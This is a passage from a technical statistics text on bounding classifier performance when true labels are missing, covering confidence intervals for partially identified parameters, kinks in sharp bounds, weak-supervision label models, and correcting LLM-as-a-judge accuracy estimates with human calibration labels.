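| 1 | 1.68 |
| 15, as in the example | 1.645 |

The multiplier varies to keep coverage from falling too low when the range is narrow. For a range of any fixed positive width, the simpler interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. But at any given sample size, some ranges are so narrow that its coverage is well below 95%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the stronger requirement of uniform coverage, under which the guarantee has to hold for wide and narrow ranges alike.

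The Imbens–Manski formula depends on the estimated width, which is uncertain. If the true range is a single point but the estimated width is two standard errors, the multiplier will be about 1.65 when it should be 1.96. In 2009, Stoye showed that the method relies on a hidden condition called superefficiency, which requires the estimated width to be unusually accurate when the true width is close to zero. According to *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), this condition holds in practice only if the estimated bounds can't cross.

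The lower bound can't exceed the upper bound if the evaluator estimates the proxy's error rate as a simple proportion of wrong labels, because that proportion is never negative. The bounds can cross if the evaluator uses the average of e instead. This average can be negative, because labelled cases whose proxy is right contribute negative terms and may have large weights. An evaluator who uses cross-fitted scores therefore can't assume superefficiency.

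Stoye proposed two other intervals. The first uses the correlation between the estimated bounds to make the interval as short as possible, but it still needs superefficiency. The second avoids that requirement by checking whether the estimated bounds are close together and, if they are, treating the range as a point when choosing the multipliers. This interval can be empty if the bounds cross by a lot, a problem that the 2020 paper's alternative avoids.

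*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) uses Stoye's critical value because the range in its setting can shrink to a point. Its proof also requires the estimated bounds to be jointly normal and the estimated covariance matrix to be consistent, so these intervals require all the same conditions on the nuisance functions. In the running example, the range is 15 standard errors wide, so the choice among these methods makes almost no difference.

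### Simulation results

Rambachan and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data. The simulations use the Γ restriction on unlabelled cases' true rates, with a lower factor of 2/3 and an upper factor of 3/2, instead of the proxy assumption.

In one set of simulations, the researchers estimated the upper bound on the true rate as a function of the covariates. They compared their method with an oracle, which ran the same regression with the true nuisance functions, and with a plug-in that used neither sample splitting nor corrected scores. With 5,000 cases and 500 covariates, their method's mean square error was 1.9% above the oracle's, and the plug-in's was 18.4% above. With 1,000 cases, the plug-in was competitive. Because the plug-in lacked both features, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

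Another set measured how often 95% confidence intervals covered a single bound on overall performance, over 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size.

| Evaluation cases | Coverage, bound on mean square error | Coverage, bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| 2,500 | 93.9% | 94.2% |

Coverage is close to 95%, though slightly low in places. With 1,000 datasets, chance would move these figures by about 0.7 percentage points. The 93.9% for 2,500 cases may be a copying error, because it repeats the figure above it and the standard error beside it is twice the actual spread of the estimates. A standard error that large should have produced coverage of nearly 100%.

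The simulated data were also fairly easy to work with. The chance of having a label was between about 0.27 and 0.73 for 95% of cases, so a labelled case rarely had to stand for many unlabelled ones. Logistic models generated both the labels and the labelled outcomes, and the comparison with the oracle used penalized logistic regression to fit the nuisance functions. An evaluator whose labels are rare in some groups can't expect the same coverage.

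### Warning signs

Extreme weights are the most common problem. The formula for the product bias divides by the fitted chance of a label. If the true chance is 0.10 and the evaluator estimates 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the agreement rate produces a bias of 0.05, slightly more than the 0.045 without any correction. In Rambachan and colleagues' proof, the bound on the error in the scores also includes a factor of one over the product of the minimum true and fitted chances. That factor is 100 if both minimums are 0.1 and 10,000 if both are 0.01.

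The standard error may not reveal the problem. Suppose that only 22 of the 1,100 labelled cases in the earlier example are flagged, so each represents about 91 unlabelled cases. The standard errors should rise from 0.008 to about 0.014. But there is a 10% chance that the proxy is right in all 22 cases. The evaluator would then estimate that the proxy makes no errors among flagged cases, and the reported standard error would fall to about 0.006. The 95% interval for the true accuracy would be 0.81 to 0.91, although an accuracy of 0.80 or 0.92 is possible.

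Evaluators should therefore check the largest weights and the number of labelled cases and proxy errors behind each part of the estimate. Capping the weights reduces the variance but can bring back the bias the correction was meant to remove. Dropping the affected cases changes the population whose accuracy is being estimated. A more cautious option is to let the true rate among those cases be anything from 0 to 1, which widens the range by at most their share of the population.

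An estimated lower bound above the upper bound is another warning sign. For accuracy, it means that the proxy's estimated error rate is negative. An excess of a fraction of a standard error is unsurprising when the true range is narrow, but a larger one suggests that the nuisance functions fit badly or that a few labelled cases dominate the average.

Cross-fitting produces predictions for cases that the learners haven't seen, so the evaluator can check the fit without fitting more models. The evaluator can test whether the fitted agreement rate predicts the proxy's errors better than a constant would, and whether about 10% of cases with a fitted chance of 0.10 of being labeled have labels. Predictions that are good on average can still have large errors in a small group, so it helps to repeat the checks on the cases with the largest weights.

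If the bounds change noticeably between splits, the evaluator should compare their spread with the standard error. A spread of 0.003 matters little when the standard error is 0.008. If the two are similar, the learners are probably unstable or some folds contain too few labelled cases. Taking the median over many splits will give a more stable estimate, but it won't remove a bias that all the splits share.

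## Estimating bounds on class performance and bounds with kinks

Root-n intervals are available for accuracy because each bound is an average and, in the running example, its formula has no kinks (corners). The true positive rate is a ratio, and its denominator is as uncertain as its numerator. Such a ratio is manageable, at least when the bounds on the true rate are smooth. When positives are rare, though, the absolute values in the sharp bounds can put kinks close to where the data lie. Near a kink, the evaluator needs an extra assumption or has to accept a wider range.

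### Solving the program in the sample

Rambachan and colleagues estimate bounds on any measure of positive-class performance by solving the linear-fractional program on the data itself. Their version for the Γ restriction uses three folds:

1. On the first fold, fit the nuisance functions.
2. On the second, regress corrected scores on the covariates to estimate the true rate among labelled cases. Multiplying this by the two Γ factors gives the limits for unlabelled cases.
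3. On the third, let each unlabelled case's true rate vary between its estimated limits, and find the arrangement that makes the ratio largest or smallest.

They prove that the error is at most of the order of 1/√n plus the product of the nuisance errors plus the root mean square error of the estimated limits. The first two terms also appear for accuracy. The third appears because step 3 inserts the fitted limits without correcting them, so their errors directly affect the estimate. If those errors shrink like n^(−1/4), the third term is of order 0.1 with 10,000 cases, compared with 0.01 for the first. The theorem also gives no limiting distribution, so it doesn't justify a confidence interval.

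The estimator did well in 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, with Γ factors of 2/3 and 3/2:

| Evaluation cases | Lower bound, mean (SD) | Upper bound, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.504 (0.015) | 0.545 (0.016) |
| 1,000 | 0.504 (0.010) | 0.544 (0.010) |
| 2,500 | 0.504 (0.007) | 0.544 (0.007) |

The bias was never more than 0.004, and the spread fell about as fast as one over the square root of n, so the theorem may be pessimistic here. But the lower bound's bias was −0.003 with both 500 and 2,500 cases, and at 2,500 that was nearly half a standard deviation. Underestimating the lower bound only makes the range a little too wide, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bias will go in that direction.

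The paper labels this measure the true positive rate, but the numbers look like the average score among true positives. About half of the simulated cases were unlabelled, so the Γ factors allow true rates from about 0.83 to 1.25 times the labelled rate. For a yes/no classifier that identifies about half of the positives, the range would be roughly 0.40 to 0.60, five times as wide as the range in the table. An average score varies much less because most of the scores were close together.

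### A normal limit for yes/no classifiers

The sample program handles any weight β0(x), but a yes/no classifier doesn't need that generality. The extreme arrangement is known in advance, so the classifier's bounds have a closed form and need no optimization. If the limits l and u are smooth, a few lines of algebra show that the estimated bounds are asymptotically normal.

Let y be the true outcome for a labelled case and the proxy for an unlabelled one, and let e be the corrected score for the proxy's errors from the accuracy bounds. As long as the proxy's errors are fewer than its positives and fewer than its negatives at every x, y + e averages to u(x) and y − e averages to l(x). Now define two scores for each case:

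a = h(y + e)

b = (1 − h)(y − e)

The upper bound on the true positive rate is θ = E[a] / (E[a] + E[b]). The evaluator averages a and b over all the cases and divides once at the end. The delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its true value, says that the estimate's error is about the average of

((1 − θ)a − θb) / (E[a] + E[b])

The standard error is the standard deviation of this expression divided by the square root of n. For the lower bound, the evaluator reverses the sign of e in both scores.

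These intervals need the same conditions on γ̂ and π̂1 as the intervals for accuracy, plus a share of positives that isn't close to zero. The bound also solves E[(1 − θ)a − θb] = 0, which is linear in θ, so Velez's results give its limiting normal distribution and a variance formula.

In the running example, with agreement rates estimated from 220 flagged and 880 unflagged cases outside the main 10,000, the results are:

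| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on true positive rate | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Upper bound on true positive rate | 0.80 | 0.027 |
| Either bound on accuracy | 0.80 or 0.92 | 0.008 |

The 95% interval for the true positive rate runs from 0.47 to 0.84. The standard errors are two to three times those for accuracy because the rate's denominator counts only positives, about a fifth of all cases. At the upper bound, 78% of the variance comes from the 880 unflagged labels, which contain only about 44 proxy errors. Doubling the number of those labels would cut the standard error from 0.027 to 0.021, while doubling the number of flagged ones would barely change it.

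Kallus and colleagues provide a close published precedent. Their bounds on racial gaps in true positive rates are also ratios with the upper and lower limits swapped between the two parts of the denominator. They prove that cross-fitted, corrected estimates are asymptotically normal for a simpler disparity, the difference in approval rates, and put the results for true positive rates, which they describe as analogous, in an appendix.

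### Averages of the score

For a general weight, such as the score itself, the extreme arrangement depends on a cut-off λ that equals the bound. The same approach still works. Write (z)₊ for z when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The upper bound is the λ that solves

E[(β0 − λ)₊u − (λ − β0)₊l] = 0

In the example with three scores, λ is 0.6475. The cases scored 0.70 contribute 0.0525 × 0.16 = 0.0084. The cases scored 0.55 and 0.10 subtract the same amount, 0.0975 × 0.03 + 0.5475 × 0.01 = 0.0084.

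To estimate λ, the evaluator replaces u with y + e and l with y − e, averages over the cases and finds where the average crosses zero. At any fixed λ, this average is approximately normal because it is an ordinary mean of corrected scores. As λ rises, its expectation falls at a rate equal to the share of positives in the extreme arrangement, 0.20 here. The standard error of the bound is therefore the standard error of the average at λ, divided by 0.20.

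This argument requires that no block of cases have a weight exactly equal to λ. Suppose the middle group's score were about 0.665 instead of 0.55. The upper bound would then also be about 0.665, and the rate of fall would be 0.20 just above it and 0.24 just below. The estimate's distribution would be lopsided, with upward errors a fifth larger than downward ones. Dividing by the smaller rate gives a standard error that is large enough for errors in either direction.

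The evaluator can also avoid the slope altogether by testing each value of λ. The upper confidence limit is then the largest value at which the average is not significantly below zero. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) use this method in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* for causal effects that are ratios. They turn "the effect is at most c" into a statement about an ordinary average, bound that average, and search over a grid of values of c.

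### Where the kinks are

So far l and u have been smooth. The general limits are |1 − γ − μ̃| and 1 − |γ − μ̃|, and each has a kink where the expression inside the bars is zero. For the lower limit, that expression is the gap

k(x) = 1 − γ(x) − μ̃(x)

which is the proxy's error rate minus the share of cases it marks positive. When k is negative, some of the proxy's positives must be real. When k is positive, the proxy must have missed some.

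The kinks cause no problem in the running example. Among unflagged cases, k is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, about six standard errors from zero, and the other kinks are further away. But in the version with half as many flagged cases and proxy positives, the proxy marks 400 of the 9,000 unflagged cases positive and mislabels 400, so k is exactly zero and the upper bound on the true positive rate is 1.00.

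Suppose an evaluator estimates k from 880 labelled unflagged cases and takes the absolute value. The estimate has a standard error of 0.0073 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, but its absolute value averages 0.0058. That average corresponds to about 52 unflagged positives that need not exist. It lowers the estimated upper bound on the true positive rate from 1.00 to about 0.94, which makes the estimated range too narrow.

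A better estimator can't remove the difficulty entirely. Ji and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Hirano and Porter, which implies that a bound such as max(p + q − 1, 0) has no regular estimator when p + q = 1. A regular estimator is one whose large-sample distribution stays the same when the true parameter values shift by an amount too small for the data to detect.

Ignoring covariates is an unattractive way to avoid kinks because it can make the bounds much wider. As with accuracy, a covariate tightens this limit only if the gap changes sign, and if the covariate is continuous, k will usually pass through zero on the way. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, which it calls somewhat extreme, of a simulated trial in which some participants don't take their assigned treatment. Without covariates, the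 bounds on the treatment's effect are wide and include zero. With two covariates, they are very narrow and exclude it. These bounds are averages of the largest or smallest of eight expressions at each x, so they have many kinks.

If there are only a few groups, the evaluator can put a confidence interval around k in each one and use the smallest absolute value inside it as the lower limit, which is zero if the interval includes zero. This method requires no assumption about the kink and adds about two standard errors of width per group. It doesn't extend to covariates with many values, for which the evaluator needs one of three other approaches.

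### Assuming that few cases lie near the kink

A kink matters less when the evaluator averages over many kinds of case, because only the cases near the kink make estimation difficult. Semenova (2023), in *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values*, uses this idea to obtain a root-n result for averages of the largest or smallest of several functions. The result covers averages of absolute values, since |k| is the larger of k and −k.

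The evaluator estimates the sign of k(x) on the other folds, as +1 or −1, and treats it as known. The score for the lower limit on the share of positives is then

D × Y* + sign × (e − (1 − D)Ỹ)

If the sign is −1 everywhere, this is the y − e used above. A wrong sign usually has little effect on the bound because it tends to happen where k is small. Suppose the gap is spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 and the estimates are off by at most 0.02. The sign can then be wrong only for the 10% of cases whose gap is within 0.02 of zero. A wrong sign in one of these cases adds an error of twice the size of the gap, or 0.02 on average, so the bound is off by at most 0.002. Halving the estimation error would reduce this to 0.0005, because it halves both the share of affected cases and the average error in each.

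This squaring requires a margin condition, which is that for small t, the share of cases with a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times t. The condition holds if the gap has a bounded density. Semenova also assumes that the sign is unique for almost every x, which rules out a group of cases exactly at the kink, and that the largest estimation error at any x shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Under these conditions, estimating the sign has no first-order effect, so the estimator has the same normal limit as it would if the evaluator knew the sign. Levis and colleagues reach a similar result for their bounds under their own margin condition.

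Accuracy at every x is a demanding requirement, and Ji and colleagues give examples in which even logistic regression or a decision tree with few covariates fails to meet it. Their theory restricts only the average error, but requires it to shrink faster. For a bound like this one under the same margin condition, the root mean square error must shrink faster than n^(−3/8), which is about 0.03 with 10,000 cases, compared with 0.1 for n^(−1/4).

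The margin condition can also hold without being useful. If two groups have gaps of 0.005 and 0.3, no case has a gap between 0 and 0.005, so the condition holds. But with a standard error of 0.007, the evaluator still can't tell the sign of the first group's gap. An evaluator can check for this problem by plotting the estimated gaps and counting the cases within one or two standard errors of zero.

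### Rounding off the corner

Another approach replaces the kinked function with a smooth one that is never tighter. For |k|, one such function is

√(k² + τ²) − τ

where τ is a small number that the evaluator chooses. It is never above |k| and never more than τ below it. The smoothed bound has a derivative everywhere, so corrected scores and cross-fitting apply without any margin condition.

The bounds become wider, and in this version they widen mainly for cases far from the kink, where they already worked well. With τ = 0.01, the highest true rate among flagged cases in the running example rises from 0.80 to 0.81, and the lowest among unflagged cases falls from 0.05 to 0.041. The upper bound on the true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

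Smoothing with a smaller τ widens the bounds less but bends the function more sharply. If the fitted gap is off by r, the corrected score can still leave an error of up to r²/(2τ) for cases near the kink. For r = 0.02, the maximum error is 0.02 with τ = 0.01 and 0.004 with τ = 0.05. An evaluator with imprecise estimates therefore has to smooth more and accept wider bounds.

Levis and colleagues offer smooth approximations for readers who don't trust the margin condition, and describe the resulting bounds as valid but conservative. Rambachan and colleagues extend their approach to bounds based on instruments, such as the random assignment of judges, where each judge gives a separate limit and the sharp bound uses the tightest. They leave margin conditions in their setting to future work.

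### Bounds that survive a wrong sign

Ji and colleagues use a different property of the same formula. For any number s between −1 and 1, s × k is at most |k|. So if the evaluator fixes a function s(x) with values in that range in advance, the average of s(X)k(X) is a lower limit on the average of |k(X)|. This limit is valid even if s is chosen badly, but a better choice makes it tighter.

This is a simple case of duality. Every candidate solution to the dual of a minimization problem gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Their method fits a model on one part of the data, uses it to pick a candidate, and estimates that candidate's value on the other part. For a bound like |k|, the candidate is an estimated sign, as in Semenova's score. When the margin condition fails, her theorem no longer applies, but the dual argument still gives a conservative bound.

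In the example with a gap of exactly zero, splitting the data removes the 52 imaginary positives, because the estimate from the second half is centred on zero whichever sign the evaluator chooses from the first half. The estimate will often be slightly negative, which is impossible for a true rate, but rounding negative estimates up to zero would bring back much of the bias. The evaluator can safely round the confidence limit instead. Using half of the data for the estimate raises its standard error from 0.0073 to about 0.0103.

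Cross-fitting would normally recover that loss, but it is risky at a kink. Ji and colleagues prove that cross-fitted limits are valid if the estimated candidate converges as the sample grows, or if it is poor enough to make the limits clearly conservative. They expect one of these conditions to hold except in pathological cases. A group at the kink is such a case, because its estimated sign keeps flipping as the sample grows, and either sign gives the right answer, so the limits are not conservative. With two folds, a nominal 95% lower limit for that group would be valid in only about 90% of samples, a problem that a single split avoids.

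The method's protection also depends on where the agreement rate γ(x) comes from. If an outside source supplies it, the evaluator can average s(X)(1 − γ(X) − Ỹ), which has no other unknown function, and the limit is valid however poor the model behind s. If γ(x) is estimated from a selected labelled subset, the average also relies on γ̂ and π̂1. In the corresponding causal problem, where the chance of treatment is unknown, Ji and colleagues generally require the product of the two estimation errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. Their strongest guarantee is for randomized experiments, where that chance is known. The equivalent here would be a labelled sample drawn at random with known probabilities, which would make bounds unnecessary.

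The choice of model also depends on whether the chance of treatment is known or estimated. In a randomized experiment, where it is known, the evaluator can try several models and keep the tightest bound, using a bootstrap to account for the search. When the chance of treatment is estimated, Ji and colleagues advise against this, because a very inaccurate model might be selected for its misleadingly tight bound. They recommend choosing the model by cross-validation within the first part of the data instead.

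| Method | Assumption about the kink | Cost in width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval around the gap in each group | None, but only practical for a few groups | About two standard errors per group |
| Margin condition | Few cases near it and no group exactly on it | None in large samples |
| Smoothing | None | Up to τ in each limit on the true rate |
| Dual bound | None for validity, a margin condition for tightness | Twice the gap for each case with the wrong sign, and a larger standard error with a single split |

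All four methods carry over to the true positive rate. Conservative limits on the true rates give conservative limits on the ratio. Under a margin condition, the evaluator can put the sign-switched scores into a and b and use the delta method as before. Semenova published a similar example, bounds on a treatment's effect that are ratios with kinks in the numerator. The denominator is point-identified, so only the numerator needs extra care.

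## Labels made by rules or by language-model judges

Keyword rules or a language model can produce proxy labels for a million cases overnight, but finding out how often those labels are wrong is harder. Developers who use many rules usually estimate the error rates from how often the rules agree with each other, without checking any case by hand. Those who use a language model usually ask people to check a few hundred of its labels.

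### Bounds from weak labels

Programmatic weak supervision trains a classifier without true outcomes. Developers write rules that each guess the label, such as "a comment with a link is spam", and may add guesses from crowd workers or existing models. A label model then estimates how likely a case is to be truly positive given its combination of guesses, called weak labels, usually by assuming that they err independently given the true outcome. The developers train the classifier on those estimates and have no true outcomes to test it on.

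*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) bounds the performance of such a classifier. Let Z be the combination of weak labels on a case. The evaluator observes X and Z together, and the label model supplies the joint distribution of Y* and Z. Nobody observes X, Y* and Z together, so many joint distributions of the three are consistent with what is available. The method finds the lowest and highest performance possible under these distributions. Within each combination of weak labels, these are Fréchet bounds.

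Suppose the proxy in the running example is the only weak label, and the label model estimates 1,800 true positives among the 2,200 proxy positives and 200 among the 7,800 proxy negatives. Only 400 proxy positives are then truly negative, so at least 1,000 of the 1,400 proxy positives that the classifier flagged are truly positive, and all 1,400 may be. These counts imply the same overall sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) for the proxy as before, so the ranges are again 0.50 to 0.80 for the true positive rate and 0.80 to 0.92 for accuracy. Because the label model also fixes the number of positives, the true positive rate has a known denominator, and bounding it doesn't require a linear-fractional program.

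For problems with more than two outcomes, Maia Polo and colleagues solve the dual problem. Let g(x, y) be 1 if the prediction for x matches the outcome y and 0 otherwise. For every outcome y and combination z, the evaluator chooses a number a(y, z). The upper bound on accuracy is the smallest value, over all such choices, of

E[max over y of {g(X, y) + a(y, Z)} − E(a(Y*, Z) | Z)]

Any choice of a gives a valid upper bound, because the maximum over y is at least as large as the value at the true outcome, g(X, Y*) + a(Y*, Z), and the second term subtracts the average of a(Y*, Z). For the lower bound, the evaluator replaces the maximum with a minimum and looks for the a that gives the largest value.

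Among the proxy positives in the example, we can set a to +c for a positive outcome and −c for a negative one. For c between −0.5 and 0.5, the expression equals 1 + 2(0.636 − 0.818)c, where 0.636 is the share flagged and 0.818 is the share truly positive. It falls to 0.818 at c = 0.5 and then rises, so at most 1,800 of the 2,200 predictions can be right.

The number of unknowns depends on the outcomes and the combinations of weak labels but not on the covariates, so the method works for text and images. But ten yes/no rules produce 1,024 combinations, many of them rare. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that a smaller, curated set of weak labels may work better.

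The best c often lies at a kink, as it does in the example. To avoid kinks, the researchers replace the maximum of several numbers b with ε log(average of exp(b/ε)), which is smooth. With two outcomes and ε = 0.014, this changes each bound by at most 0.01. Unlike the smoothing used earlier for absolute values, it makes the estimated range too narrow, because the smooth version is never above the real maximum. An evaluator can allow for this by moving each end outward by 0.01.

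The estimated smooth bounds are approximately normally distributed, and their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases used to compute them. The theorem requires the label model's sample to grow faster than n, so that the label model's sampling error becomes negligible. The standard error omits this sampling error, so it is too small when the two samples are similar in size.

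Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmark datasets and a collection of posts from white supremacist forums. They compared a label model fitted with true outcomes to Snorkel, a standard label model fitted without them. The results for two datasets with more than two classes follow.

| Dataset | Label model | Range for accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 classes) | Fitted with true outcomes | 0.46 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
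| AG News (4 classes) | Snorkel | 0.42 to 0.90 | 0.76 |
| SemEval (9 classes) | Fitted with true outcomes | 0.54 to 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SemEval (9 classes) | Snorkel | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.56 |

Every range contained the actual accuracy. The ranges were narrow for YouTube spam and two video datasets, but the AG News ranges covered about half the scale. On the two video datasets, choosing among 40 candidate models by their lower bounds also gave better results than choosing with 100 true labels.

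In another experiment, the only weak labels for YouTube spam came from three prompts to the language model Llama 2, and the bounds were too wide to be useful. Adding five good rules narrowed and raised the bounds, while adding random labels did neither. But the researchers picked the five rules by comparing them with the true outcomes, which an evaluator who sees only the proxy can't do.

### If the label model is wrong

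Maia Polo and colleagues prove that if the label model's probabilities are off by at most δ for every combination of weak labels, each smooth bound is off by at most a constant times δ. For the accuracy of a yes/no classifier, the constant is 1 before smoothing, because each bound moves one for one with the share of positives in a group.

An overconfident label model makes the range for the classifier's accuracy too narrow, so the evaluator becomes overconfident too. Suppose several rules share a mistake, and the label model treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. It might then estimate that 95% of the proxy positives and 1% of the proxy negatives are truly positive, when the correct shares are 81.8% and 2.6%. The range for accuracy would shrink from 0.80–0.92 to 0.84–0.88. Each end would move by only 0.04, but the range would be a third of its correct width.

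Another theorem bounds the width of the range using the entropy of Y* given Z. It implies that the range shrinks to a point when the weak labels determine the true label. The bound is very loose. In the running example, it allows a width of 1.26, while the actual width is 0.12.

### Correcting a judge's score

A language-model judge labels a system's output, such as an answer to a question, as correct or incorrect. Here Y* is a person's verdict, Ỹ is the judge's, and the system's accuracy is the share of outputs with Y* = 1. This accuracy is the true rate, so the inversion formula gives it without an assumption about how the judge's errors relate to a classifier's.

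*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 as its main illustration. This judge accepts 54% of outputs from a system that is right 40% of the time, and 84% from a system that is right 90% of the time. The raw acceptance rate overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

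To correct the score, the evaluator needs a calibration sample, in which both people and the judge have assessed each output. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity, estimated from m1 correct outputs, and q0 its specificity, estimated from m0 incorrect ones. If p is the raw score on n other outputs and θ is the corrected accuracy, the variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

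More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. A poor judge makes the denominator small, which multiplies the variance by 25 when q0 = q1 = 0.6. For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count.

They simulated this judge with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, running 10,000 trials at each of 21 true accuracies. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the bias is small. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

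They also estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals covered the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. The intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

An evaluator who has paid for human labels could ignore the judge and estimate accuracy as the share of outputs that people call correct. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 before the corrected estimate can have a lower variance than the human-only estimate, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. When both are 0.90, the corrected estimate has a lower variance only if the true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for lower variance, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini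 met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

### Using the human labels twice

That comparison uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If people labelled a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, the same labels also measure the system's accuracy directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out how to use the labels for both purposes.

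Let μ(1) be the share of truly correct outputs among those the judge accepts, and μ(0) the share among those it rejects. The evaluator estimates both from the labelled sample, averages μ(Ỹ) over all outputs, and adds the average of Y* − μ(Ỹ) over the labelled ones. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of outputs, and people find that 75% of the accepted ones and 12.5% of the rejected ones are correct. The estimate is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. (The added average is zero here, because μ consists of proportions from the labelled sample itself.)

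Statisticians call this estimator efficient because no regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples. For yes/no verdicts, maximum likelihood and prediction-powered inference with an optimally chosen weight on the judge have the same large-sample variance as this estimator. Ordinary prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge full weight, has a higher variance, and the inversion formula's is higher still.

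The table applies their variance formulas to a system that is right half the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70, and there are 200 human labels and 1,000 other outputs.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Inversion formula | 0.052 |
| Human labels alone | 0.035 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.034 |
| Efficient estimator | 0.029 |

The efficient estimator is as precise as an estimate from about 290 human labels alone. Unlimited verdicts from this judge would raise that number only to 320, because the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human one.

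Chen, Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 2,000 outputs in each of many settings, varying the true accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, and the labelled share from 1% to 10%. All the corrected 90% intervals had coverage of about 90% or more. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the efficient intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. For the weakest judge, the inversion formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones, and with only about 20 labels its estimates were also noticeably biased.

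In a separate simulation, the true outcome was a continuous quality level and the judge gave ratings from 1 to 3. When quality rose unevenly with the rating, a tuned weight no longer gave full efficiency. Estimating the average quality at each rating separately gave narrower intervals.

The results on real data were less encouraging. The researchers used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random 10% as labelled. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 splits, the efficient 90% intervals had coverage close to 90% and an average width of 0.27 to 0.30, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the inversion formula. But a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added no precision. The true win rates were between 0.45 and 0.52, so none of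 these intervals could reliably show which model people preferred.

The inversion formula's one advantage is that it tolerates a calibration sample with a different success rate from the system's. Suppose the judge is as before, 50% of the system's outputs are correct, and 75% of the calibration outputs are correct. The judge accepts 60% of the system's outputs and 75% of the calibration outputs. Because the judge's acceptance rate on the calibration sample matches the true success rate there, prediction-powered inference makes no correction and reports 0.60, while the inversion formula recovers 0.50. Lee and colleagues simulated shifts of this kind and found that only the inversion formula stayed unbiased. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample and leave such shifts to future work.

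### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without human labels, verdicts alone from several models, or from one model asked several times, leave the share of cases that are truly positive anywhere between 0 and 1. The verdicts might have the same distribution for positive and negative cases, in which case they carry no information about the truth and any share fits the data. Perfect agreement doesn't rule this out, because the models may all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as a swear word in a harmless sentence.

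Assuming that positive cases get at least as many "yes" verdicts as negative ones doesn't help, because the assumption still allows both to get the same number. More data doesn't help either, because any valid 95% confidence interval based on verdicts alone would have to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

If three judges are better than chance and their errors are independent given the true label, an evaluator can calculate the share of positives from the covariance of each pair of verdicts and the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means. But language models share training data and methods, and their errors overlap. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer reanalyzed verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 on 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. The models unanimously called 4.3% of the non-toxic responses toxic, compared with about 0.3%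 if they had erred independently at their individual rates. They also unanimously cleared 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with 4.5% under independence.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) gives a simulated example in which three judges share some of their errors. The formula that assumes independent errors estimates the success rate at 0.502, when the true rate is 0.525. Allowing for the actual amount of dependence gives a range of 0.413 to 0.597. An evaluator can't learn that amount from the judges' verdicts, so they have to estimate it from human labels or set a limit on it in advance.

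Chen, Rambachan and Tamer base their bounds on outside calibration. Suppose a judge has sensitivity of at least *a* and specificity of at least *b*, and marks a fraction *w* of cases positive. It marks at least a fraction *a* of the true positives as positive, so the true share of positives is at most *w*/*a*. It marks at most a fraction 1 − *b* of the true negatives as positive, so the true share of positives is at least (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*. These bounds are sharp for a yes/no judge and allow any dependence among judges.

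In the toxicity data, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, and marked 56.2% of responses toxic. If these rates are minimums, the true share of toxic responses is between 0.497 and 0.707. If they are exact, the inversion formula gives 0.650, which matches the experts' figure because the rates come from the same 1,000 responses. The range reflects that the judge may do better on new data than its minimum rates.

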